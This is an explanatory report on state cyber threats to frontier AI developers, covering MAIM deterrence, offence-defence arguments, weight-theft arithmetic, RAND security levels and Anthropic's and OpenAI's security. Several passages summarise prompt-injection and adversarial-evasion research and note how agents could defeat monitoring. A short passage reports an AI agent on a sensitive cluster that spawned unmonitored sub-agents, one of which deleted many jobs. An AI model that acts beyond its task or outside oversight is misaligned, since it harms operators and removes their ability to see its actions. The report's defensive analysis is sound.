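3. They could do so, because frontier training depends on large data centres that are hard to hide, poorly secured laboratories and a fragile chip supply.
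4. Each government knows this, so it has a reason not to make the attempt.

A state might begin with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, eventually, wider hostilities. Each step gives the rival a chance to stop. The three authors also want governments to allow inspections, build data centres away from cities and discuss what would trigger an attack.

MAIM threatens to stop the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make this distinction in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to their critics, and compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

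### Whether a rival could see it coming

A spy agency can count chips and data centres, but AI also improves through better algorithms, which satellite images don't show. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. It might also overlook a new model design and react too late.

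Arnold's example of a missed advance is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised US officials in January 2025. The example looks weaker now that US agencies dispute how cheaply DeepSeek developed its models, but his larger worry doesn't depend on it. If each side expects the other to strike at the first sign of a breakthrough, each has a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to build superintelligence, a race that could happen with or without MAIM. They think inspections would make it less dangerous. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a government that expects to keep its project secret has less reason to fear it.

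The states would also need a red line, a point at which sabotage begins. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design the next generation without people. They cite projections that superintelligence would follow within months to years. Abecassis considers that line far too late, because others think the process could be much faster. He also finds the plan for inspections circular, since a state would need to threaten sabotage to get inspections, but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

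Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line need not be exact. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is limited because a power outage is obvious to everyone, while outsiders can't easily tell whether people are still directing a laboratory's research.

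### Whether sabotage would work, and at what cost

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would stop a determined state. Such a state could rebuild its data centres, move the training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. Abecassis has seen the United States and China sabotage each other in several tabletop exercises, but the attacks never halted AI development. He admits this is a small sample.

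Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Protecting them would take time and money that the state could otherwise spend on the AI itself. The Gulf attacks lend some support to both sides. A few drones disabled computing for more than six months, but the attacks also led the UAE to consider dispersing and burying its next campus.

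A simple calculation shows why a delay may not be enough to deter. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, *G* the value of success and *C* the cost of trying. A state that only weighs averages will try if

(1 − *s*) × *G* > *C*

If success is worth 100 times the cost, sabotage must work more than 99% of the time to deter a government that weighs only the expected payoff. Governments don't usually decide this way, and Abecassis acknowledges that leaders who fear losing a huge investment might hold back even if the risk of sabotage were much lower. But fear that a rival will succeed first could make them more willing to try.

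*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises a further objection. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote it, a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, much the same loss as the attack would cause, so it might as well carry on and hope it isn't attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat need not stop all AI development. If rivals attack only the most dangerous methods, such as fully autonomous research, a state can keep its programme by choosing safer ones. This is probably their best reply, but it relies on rivals being able to tell the methods apart.

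The attacker also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that the bid for dominance is the real aggression, and that governments will come to accept sabotage as self-defence once they understand the stakes. That may happen, but Iran's strikes are poor evidence for it. Iran was already under attack when it launched them, so they don't show that a state would start a conflict with a nuclear power to stop a training run.

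RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller would rather make AI systems harder to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), they argue that a more resilient AI industry would help deter conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, fear that a secretive, heavily protected AI race would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation.

The two approaches conflict over whether data centres should be protected. A bank in the Gulf needs its computing to survive an attack, while MAIM depends on training sites remaining vulnerable. A government could protect the sites that serve users and leave the training sites exposed. But many chips can do either job, so a rival might not believe that the protected ones were only serving users.

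## Why might a state attacker hold the advantage?

Security analysts often say that attacking a computer system is easier than defending it. They call this comparison the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Seven arguments suggest that the balance favours a state over the AI developers and armed forces it attacks. Most predate modern AI, and some apply as much to an amateur hacker as to an intelligence service.

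| Argument | General to hacking or peculiar to AI | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker needs only one open path | General | Any attacker, especially one who can keep trying |
| Attackers can reuse tools and access | General | States and large criminal groups |
| Intruders can stay hidden for a long time | General | Mainly states, which can wait for results |
| Nobody can take back stolen information | General, but stolen weights are a finished product | Any thief |
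| Developers can't simply patch a trained model | Peculiar to AI | Anyone who can query the model; mainly states if it is secret |
| Companies lack classified intelligence and are in a hurry | General, but sharper in the AI race | States |
| Victims can't be sure who attacked them | General, but with AI they may not know whether anyone did | Mainly states |

### One open path

An attacker needs only one path into a system, so a defender has to close them all. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a study for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, bases this argument on the number of flaws in modern software. Most software has so many that nobody can find and fix them all in practice, and finding one is usually less work than patching the rest.

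AI developers have the same problem outside their software, since each of the many kinds of attack RAND lists can offer a separate route to the weights. A developer could secure its main servers perfectly and still lose the weights because someone left a copy on a less secure machine.

But the first weakness an attacker finds rarely gives direct access to the weights. An intruder who gets into an employee's laptop still has to take several more steps, and the defender may need to notice only one of them. RAND's benchmark for stopping the most capable states requires eight independent layers of security. If an attacker had an even chance of passing each layer, it would pass all eight about once in 256 attempts. The defender can therefore have the advantage against a single attempt, and the attacker's advantage depends on being able to try again.

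### Fifty attempts

If each attempt is independent and has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, with *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 50).

Adding steps to an attack helps the defender less when the attacker can try many times. Suppose each attempt requires five steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of passing each one. A single attempt then succeeds only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), but 50 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. The defender would need 13 steps to bring the chance of a success in 50 attempts below 10%.

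All of this assumes that a failed attempt changes nothing, which is often wrong. A failure can alert the defender, who then closes the path and looks for similar ones. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that an attacker will probably have to refine a prompt injection attack, so a defender who watches for failed actions may catch it early.

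The next table starts with the same 8% chance and lets the defender learn from each failure.

| Effect of each failed attempt | Chance that at least one of 50 succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Cuts the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 55% |
| Cuts the next attempt's chance by half | 15% |

In the last case, the first three attempts alone have a 13% chance of success, so the other 47 add almost nothing.

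Attempts can also fail for a shared reason. If half of all developers have a weakness that gives each attempt a 10% chance of success, and the other half don't have it, the average chance is still 5%. But at least one of 50 attempts against a single developer would succeed only about half the time, because repetition doesn't help against a developer without the weakness.

If the defender doesn't notice a failed attempt, the attacker can try again. An intruder who fails at the fourth step but keeps its foothold doesn't have to repeat the first three. Two tries at each of the five steps raise the chance of completing the attack from 8% to 42%, and three tries raise it to 72%. An attacker can also use what it has learned against another developer that hasn't seen the attack.

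The record of QTFY, a hacking group linked to China, is similarly mixed. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, lists a sample of the group's activity since 2018. In eight of the 23 entries the group failed to get in, including attempts on a US election system in 2019 and again in 2026. It also failed to get into the Department of Energy's network in 2018, but in September 2024 it used zero-days at three of the department's laboratories. The agencies chose which entries to include, so the sample doesn't give a success rate, but it does show that the group could fail for years and still return with better tools.

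### Tools that pay for themselves

RAND warns against judging a state's willingness to attack by the full price of the attack, because a state that already has the tool pays only to use it again. For example, an analyst might estimate that a way of running code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, and wrongly conclude that hardly anyone would use it on one target.

For example, a service might spend $2 million developing a tool and $20,000 each time it uses it. A single operation would cost just over $2 million, but 40 operations would cost an average of $70,000 each. The defender at the 41st target would face a tool that took $2 million to develop, while the attacker would spend only another $20,000 to use it.

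QTFY worked this way. Its scanning system, QScan, had more than 200 ready-made programs for exploiting known flaws. On one day in 2024 it processed over two million tasks, although many were ordinary scans rather than break-in attempts. In May 2024 the group used QScan with an exploit for one company's network gateways and took data from more than 300 organisations.

Uren (2026) reports in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that QTFY kept nearly a decade of scan results in a database. When a new flaw became known, the group could look up promising targets instead of scanning the internet again.

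Reusing an attack tool is risky, because each operation may expose it and lead the product's maker to fix the flaw for everybody. Reuse also works best on widely used products. A frontier developer uses the same browsers and routers as other companies, but the systems that guard its weights may be unique, and RAND says the most capable operations have teams that tailor their work to each target. Reuse therefore probably helps a state more with getting into the network than with getting the weights out.

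Big criminal groups also reuse their tools, but a state can keep a tool, or undetected access to a network, for years without earning anything from it.

### Time spent undetected

RAND's claim that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years may be too strong. It cites a 2017 study of how long zero-day flaws last, which isn't the same as how long intruders stay hidden. More recent figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, malware that hides on network equipment, lasted nearly 400 days.

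These figures are probably too low for the best attackers, because Mandiant can only count intrusions that someone eventually found. But even four months may be enough time to steal a model. A thief copying a two-terabyte model over 122 days would need to send only about 1.5 megabits a second, about as much as one low-resolution video stream. The size of the weights gives the defender the best chance of noticing a theft, and copying them slowly reduces that chance.

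Long intrusions are also harder to investigate. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days. If they discover an intruder 400 days after the break-in, they have no record of the first ten months, so they can't tell how the intruder got in or everything they took. An AI developer in that position couldn't be confident that its model weights hadn't been stolen.

Criminals could wait just as quietly, but they usually have less reason to. Kutscher says criminal groups aim for immediate impact, while spies aim to stay. Defenders have improved at spotting both. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, up from 43% the year before. The patient attacker's advantage depends on how hard the defender looks and how long the defender keeps records.

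### No way to undo a theft

A developer can't undo the theft of a model's weights, though it can retrain a corrupted model and, given time and money, rebuild a damaged data centre. In August 2026, the US government seized domains that QTFY's systems depended on. This disrupted future operations but couldn't recover what the group had already taken.

The defender has to protect a secret for as long as it matters. If the chance of theft is 5% a year, it is 14% over three years and 40% over ten. The risk therefore depends heavily on how long the secret stays valuable. Better models soon overtake a frontier model, but an algorithmic insight may stay valuable for longer if nobody else discovers or publishes it first.

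The difficulty of recovering stolen secrets helps an attacker only when it is after information. It makes a successful attack harder to repair, but doesn't make any single attack more likely to work. Attackers' own secrets are just as hard to recover once exposed. The US agencies, for example, published lists of QTFY's files and internet addresses. Any organisation can now search its own network for them, so the group will have to replace much of what it built.

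### Flaws that developers can't simply patch

A programmer can fix a flaw in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines of code, but a trained model has no such lines. If an altered file or image fools the model, the developer has to retrain it on examples of the deception, which can change how it treats other inputs. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes two specialists who compare this to whack-a-mole.

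Hoffman writes about models that guard computer networks, for instance by recognising malware. In one case, researchers found that a Cylance antivirus product associated certain strings of characters with harmless files. When they added these strings to 384 malicious files, the product passed 84% of them as harmless. Cylance said it fixed the flaw soon afterwards and denied that the trick was universal. Developers can evidently fix a particular weakness, but they cannot know how many others remain.

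Repeated attempts also favor the attacker. Hoffman cites a CrowdStrike scientist's calculation that an attacker with 500 tries has a better than 99% chance of beating a detector that catches 99% of attacks. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful because 500 similar files may all fail in the same way. But an attacker who has bought or stolen a copy of the detector can test against it in private, so the defender neither sees the failed attempts nor learns from them.

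Hoffman draws two propositions from this work. First, attackers may have to break in long before they plan to strike, so that they can study the model or plant a flaw while the developer is still training it. This is because fooling a model reliably requires knowing its particular flaws, and the public can't usually query the models that guard important networks. Second, defenders may have to break into the attacker's network to find out which deceptions to expect, because they can't prepare a model for every possible one.

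Both propositions would favour states over other attackers and over companies. An intelligence service can spend months preparing an attack that its government may never order. A company generally can't break into a foreign service's network to learn what it is planning. In August 2026 the Trump administration decided to enlist private hackers, but Uren describes their targets as cybercriminals, not foreign governments.

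The same two propositions could make conflict between states more likely. A government that finds an intruder in its network can't easily tell whether the other side is improving its own defences or preparing to attack. Hoffman expects both sides to have more reason to break in and more reason to fear the other's intrusions.

Hoffman calls this forecast speculative, and it assumes that the weaknesses researchers knew about in 2021 would persist. So far they have, at least in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against harmful requests and prompt injection and got past all of them, in most cases with a success rate above 90%. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they were testing whether the defences could fail, not how many resources it would take to break them. A state is more likely than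 most attackers to have that much computing power.

David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete solution. He contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat whatever the user enters as data, but a language model has no such separation between instructions and data.

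A developer can still limit the damage with ordinary software around the model. David C recommends giving a model that reads a stranger's email no more power than the stranger would have. This works well against harmful actions, such as sending a file, but helps much less when the danger is that the model will miss something. For example, restricting a drone's permissions won't make it detect a launcher whose markings trigger a backdoor.

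The argument is therefore strongest for deception. It has little bearing on stealing weights or cutting a data centre's power, where the attacker mostly faces ordinary security.

### Companies against intelligence services

Most frontier developers are companies, and state attackers have knowledge that companies lack. RAND found that even some senior security specialists are unfamiliar with certain tools that states use, or assume the tools can't work. RAND also identified eight methods of attack that are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of OC4 or OC5 operations. A security team that has only faced criminals would have had little reason to prepare for these methods.

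The experts RAND consulted disagreed about what would stop a capable state. Some thought the defences RAND recommends against major criminal groups would stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company without access to classified cases has few ways to judge who is right.

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve security level 5 (SL5), the level meant to stop OC5 operations, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. That judgement is now two years old, but some of the measures RAND recommended could take years to put in place.

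Those measures also slow down research. RAND's experts argued most about the ones that would do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. If only one developer adopts such measures, it may fall behind its rivals. Withers expects competition to push developers to release AI quickly, possibly with less effort to address its usefulness to attackers, and the same pressure probably affects how well they guard it.

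Competition also gives developers a reason to take security seriously, since a company that loses its secrets may lose its lead. But if a foreign army gets the model, much of the harm falls on the country, and the company may not count that harm when it decides how much to spend on security.

Companies do have some intelligence of their own. Researchers at Lumen, a US telecoms company, discovered two of the three large Chinese hacking networks that the US government has disrupted since late 2023. Defenders can also share what they find, which Withers notes is harder for attackers who have to work in secret. Governments also issue warnings, but QTFY had been active for eight years by the time the agencies published theirs. Such warnings are more useful against an attacker's old methods than against the ones it is saving for an important target.

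### Doubtful attribution

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. A threat of punishment deters an attacker only if it expects the victim to identify it and respond. Let *G* be what a government expects to gain from an attack, *C* the cost of the punishment and *q* the chance of receiving it. A government that weighs only these averages has a reason to hold back if

*q* × *C* > *G*

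If the attack is worth $200 million and the punishment would cost $1 billion, *q* has to be more than 20%.

Withers points out that it is hard for a victim to identify the intruder, and also hard to prove that a government backed and approved the operation. The intruder's purpose may be unclear too, because the same access can be used for spying or sabotage. In the Ding case, prosecutors could show who took Google's files, but the judge did not think they had shown that he meant to help the Chinese government when he took them.

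States make attribution harder by sending their traffic through other people's equipment. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes how Chinese state-sponsored hackers used a network of more than 200,000 hijacked consumer devices. An attack through such a network can seem to the victim to come from an ordinary household. Criminals use hijacked devices too, but a state can also deny responsibility through diplomatic channels and refuse to hand over the suspects.

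Using contractors also makes it easier for a state to deny an attack. According to the FBI, NSA and CNMF, QTFY belongs to a private company in Nanjing, and its members bought and sold hacking tools and access to victims' networks on a freelance market. Finding one of those tools on a network therefore wouldn't prove who had used it, or for whom.

Despite all this, the US agencies named the company. They also listed two units of China's Ministry of State Security that did business with it, and said that Chinese government personnel in four places had used its traffic-hiding system. Outsiders can't check all the evidence. Still, a determined investigator can evidently trace even a well-hidden operation, though it may take years.

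Naming the attackers hasn't stopped the attacks, though. QTFY's was the third such Chinese network the US had disrupted since December 2023, and Uren reports that a sister network of the first has more than doubled in size since then. The US had already attributed the second to a Chinese technology company. This suggests that weak punishment matters at least as much as doubtful attribution. Beijing may expect the US to identify its hackers eventually, and may consider the consequences tolerable.

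AI tools can leave investigators with less evidence of who was behind an attack. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems, and the Israeli firm that reported the attack couldn't determine which model had run them. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a source (Lee, *Dark models*, 2026). If the attackers had used an American company's service, its records might have helped identify them.

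The victim of an attack on an AI system may not know that it was attacked. Models sometimes develop strange shortcuts without any tampering, and faulty chips can ruin a training run as effectively as sabotage can. If a targeting model misses a row of launchers, an enemy may have corrupted it, or its developer may have trained it on too few pictures of launchers. A government can hardly threaten to retaliate for an attack that it can't distinguish from a supplier's mistake.

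## What holds state attackers back, and how well are AI developers protected?

A state that wants to steal a frontier model's weights has to get a huge file past the developer's controls, risk exposing tools it needs elsewhere, and use the model before a better one replaces it. These limits make weight theft harder and less rewarding, but they do much less to protect algorithmic insights. They also don't make developers safe, and Anthropic itself says no frontier developer can yet stop the most sophisticated state hackers.

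### Narrow exits

A developer can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. Customers need only the model's answers, which are short pieces of text, so the outgoing connection can be far too slow to send the weights out quickly. Suppose a site sends out 10 megabytes of answers a second, and a thief hides stolen data in an extra 1% of traffic. At that rate, 100 kilobytes a second, two terabytes of weights would take about 231 days to copy out.

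The thief could first shrink the file by rounding each weight from 16 bits to four. That would cut the time to about 58 days, though the copy would probably perform somewhat worse. An intruder who controls the developer's software might also raise a limit set in that software, so RAND recommends a physical limit on the connection.

The limit only works if it covers every route out. As developers expand, they copy weights to new data centres over connections fast enough to carry the whole file, and a thief may find one of those easier to use. The limit also does almost nothing to protect insights, since an engineer can memorise them.

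### The cost of getting caught

Even the leading cyber powers can run only a handful of OC5 operations a year. An intelligence service that uses one against an AI developer can't use the same people and tools against a foreign defence ministry. If the operation is discovered, the service may also have to replace those tools, as QTFY now has to.

The risk of a diplomatic dispute seems to be a weaker restraint, at least on spying. In December 2026, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. China denied it. If the suspicion is correct, that risk didn't prevent an attack on even the agencies that hunt foreign spies, so it is unlikely to prevent one on a private company.

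Stealing a model that the US government considered decisive might bring a stronger response than ordinary spying does. But the fear of retaliation should still restrain sabotage more than theft, because a state can hope to steal a model without anyone noticing, but can't hope to bomb a data centre unnoticed.

### How fast a stolen model ages

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A few months earlier, it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by about three months on average. Both estimates rest on benchmark scores, so they are weak evidence about skills that benchmarks miss.

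If a state's own developers are seven months behind, and it takes four months to steal a model and get it working, the theft gains about three months. The state could repeat the theft with each new model, but it would risk discovery each time. Downloading an open model is free and safe, and the state gives up only a few months.

This is a good reason not to steal an ordinary commercial model, but a weaker reason not to steal one whose developer restricts access. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only and gives the public Fable 5, which has the same weights with broader safeguards. A thief who took the weights would have the restricted model. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, and Epoch's comparison of public models can't measure the lead those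 internal models provide.

Some abilities also stay useful after better models appear. In December, US officials disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software that could break some encryption standards (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). The National Security Agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread, according to Daily Sabah. But anyone who stole such software could use it on messages collected years earlier, even if better models had come out since.

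A lead of a few months may also become more valuable. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI. A state that stole such a model could use it to build the next one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people expecting a lot from its models, but a state deciding whether to steal one may share those expectations.

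### Tacit knowledge

States that steal military technology have often gained less from it than they hoped. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli attribute this to the growing complexity of weapons. Modern weapons have so many interacting parts that building them takes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that engineers gain from experience and can't fully write down. Because stolen plans don't include this knowledge, the state that copies them still has to repeat many of the original builder's mistakes, and by then the original builder has developed something newer.

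Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new battleships fairly quickly. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, even though it could use cyber espionage and buy many components on the world market.

The argument applies poorly to model weights, because they are a finished product rather than plans for one, and a thief can copy them at almost no cost. The thief can also run them without understanding why they work. A two-terabyte model fits in the memory of 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, so a few dozen chips would probably be enough to run one copy. Engineers who already run large open models would know most of what they needed to run a stolen one.

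Serving the stolen model to millions of people would take far more chips. A state with few chips could still reserve the model for its most important work, such as hacking or weapons research.

Tacit knowledge matters more once the thief wants to improve the model or build it into a military system. A copy of the models inside Maven wouldn't include Maven's data sources or trained staff. The argument about tacit knowledge also applies fairly well to algorithmic insights and hardware designs. The files Linwei Ding took from Google described how to build an AI supercomputer, but his start-up would still have had to build one. A state can get around this limit by hiring the engineers, who bring their experience with them.

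### Five security levels

RAND's scale of defences has five security levels (SL1 to SL5), and each is meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number. RAND published the levels for model weights in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted them to algorithmic insights in 2026. The measures below come mostly from the 2026 version.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
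|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security, such as strong passwords and updated software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers on low-priority jobs | Industry best practice across the company |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Formal classification of data, a programme to detect disloyal staff, separated networks and checks on suppliers |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Isolated rooms shielded against leaking signals, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication |
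| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stricter versions of the SL4 measures, with eight independent layers of defence around the weights |

From SL2 upwards, the insight levels depend increasingly on compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their job requires. An engineer who prepares training data, for instance, might never learn how the model's architecture works. This reduces the number of people who could give away a complete technique, whether for a bribe or by accident.

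Protecting model weights requires some different measures, because the weights are a single file that a developer can lock up. RAND advises developers to keep few copies, store them on closely monitored servers, and give few people access. For the top security levels, it recommends physical limits on outgoing data, fully isolated networks for research, and special hardware that runs the model without releasing the weights.

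A developer can protect its two kinds of secret at different levels, such as SL4 for weights and only SL2 for insights if it thinks a state is more likely to go after the weights. Weak protection for the weights also puts insights at risk, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

The levels are expert judgements about what should be enough, and no public test has confirmed them. People also disagree about which level to aim for. *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, proposes that developers of early transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) be able to stop all but the most sophisticated state attacks. A reader replied that this sounds like SL4, which wouldn't stop a state's top-priority operations, and that such a model would obviously be a top priority. The objection is persuasive, because *The Checklist*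 predicts that the weights will be among the most sought-after resources in the world.

### Why SL4 and SL5 slow research

AI researchers try many ideas quickly. They download new software, discuss results with colleagues and run experiments from home. On an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet, staff have to inspect new software before carrying it in and check results before taking them out. Compartmentalisation adds to the delay, because the colleague who could solve a problem may not be allowed to hear about it.

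Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights. A developer can restrict access to the weights without changing how most employees work, but protecting ideas requires limits on what researchers say, write and show on their screens.

In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems as they would look under extreme security. It put most of the effort into testing how much the extra security would slow people down, and did not concentrate on matching the physical security. Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, but its roadmap gives no figure for the lost productivity.

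Anthropic aims to complete a general hardening of its security by July 2027, several months after the earliest date it thinks its models could automate large-scale research. It hopes to finish sooner, but if it doesn't, its most valuable models could exist before the defences meant to protect them.

A company can't achieve all of this alone. It can't check job applicants against government files, so a foreign service may be able to place a recruit whom official vetting would have caught. It also can't easily find out whether a foreign service has tampered with a supplier's equipment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers who may eventually need SL4 or SL5 to start planning their buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now, because these can take years.

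### Where developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* describes Rosen as now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

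Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company limits what it publishes about its defences to avoid helping attackers. RAND did not return Reuters' messages. Anthropic's reply is fair, since an outside reviewer could easily miss a control that the company keeps secret, or overestimate one that works badly in practice. So the public can't know whether Anthropic is slightly above or below SL3.

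Anthropic had already conceded the larger finding, so it doesn't depend on RAND's access. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic wrote in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its protections aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel chains of zero-days. The company said no frontier developer is currently protected against such attackers.

Anthropic calls its current standard of protection ASL-3, which belongs to a different scale from RAND's. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the company's policy, which says the standard covers attackers including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The policy leaves out insiders whom a state has recruited. The critic points out that "corporate spies" would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon,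 which are hard to defend against because they run the data centres that AI developers rent. The critic concludes that Anthropic probably falls short of its own standard.

The risk report lists ten controls on the weights. Several address a particular stage of a theft:

- Two people have to approve access to the weights, so one bribed employee isn't enough.
- Staff use physical security keys, which are much harder to steal over the internet than passwords.
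- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session is useful.
- Only approved programs can run, which blocks much of an intruder's software.
- Limits on outgoing data slow the copying.

These measures are sensible, but Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten, and the public version doesn't show which six. Outsiders therefore don't know how well the controls work.

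Some of Anthropic's incidents are relevant to whether it has reached SL3, which requires protection against insiders. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which was accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed off the route the same day. The contractors did not get any model weights.

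In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents that the first agent started. One of these later agents deleted a large number of other jobs, and staff discovered the agents only because of the damage. The damage was apparently accidental, but a spy who had used an agent to read files quietly might have gone unnoticed.

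Anthropic let an employee of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking part of its monitoring. The employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The company deserves credit for publishing these problems. A developer that disclosed nothing might look safer only because nobody could see its failures.

OpenAI has said less in reply to the report. It told the *Financial Times* that protecting its models is a top priority and that it uses several layers of defence, including AI, according to Politis' Greek-language account of the newspaper's reporting. In that account, OpenAI doesn't say which attackers it expects to stop. The reply isn't enough to judge whether OpenAI is better or worse protected than Anthropic.

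On this evidence, both companies are somewhere near SL3, and neither has claimed to be able to stop a capable state. SL3 isn't designed to stop the OC4 operations that leading cyber powers run routinely, so the companies are exposed to those as well as to rare, top-priority attacks.

Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity at suppliers whose security varies, and it thinks models are improving faster than defences. Stealing weights may also become more attractive relative to other kinds of copying as developers check customers more carefully and make distillation less useful.

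### Who should fix it

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would make up for companies' weak incentive to consider the harm to the country. If it applied to all American developers, it would also stop less careful ones from gaining an advantage over those that slow down.

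Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy shows the limits of voluntary action. It separates what the company will do by itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. A commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the security recommendation names RAND's SL4. So Anthropic thinks the industry should reach SL4 but hasn't promised to reach it itself if its competitors don't.

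A rule would still need a way to check compliance. An inspector can confirm that two people must approve access to the weights, but it is much harder to confirm that a zero-day couldn't bypass that requirement. A law requiring SL5 might be impossible to obey, since RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could achieve it.

Rosen wants the government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help. This would be cheaper than rebuilding the developers' networks, and the developers would learn which attacks to prepare for first. But intelligence agencies may hesitate to reveal what they know about a foreign service's tools, because a leak could lead the service to replace those tools. The developers would also need staff with security clearances to receive the information.

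Secure hardware could reduce the need to trust staff. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so an administrator who copies the server's memory gets unreadable data. A sealed module that holds the weights and lets only answers out would go further. Both would make remote theft much harder if they worked, though a state might still tamper with the hardware before delivery.

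For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank such measures by importance. The group ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first and sharing information about threats and incidents second. Confidential computing came fourth, public-private partnerships sixth, auditing protocols for AI companies seventh and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

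Their ranking by cost-effectiveness was quite different. A shared library of security tools and guidance came first, standards for expert test attacks second, and information sharing sixth. None of the top six was a hardware measure. This fits the rest of the evidence, because hardware might achieve more against a state but takes longer and costs more to build.

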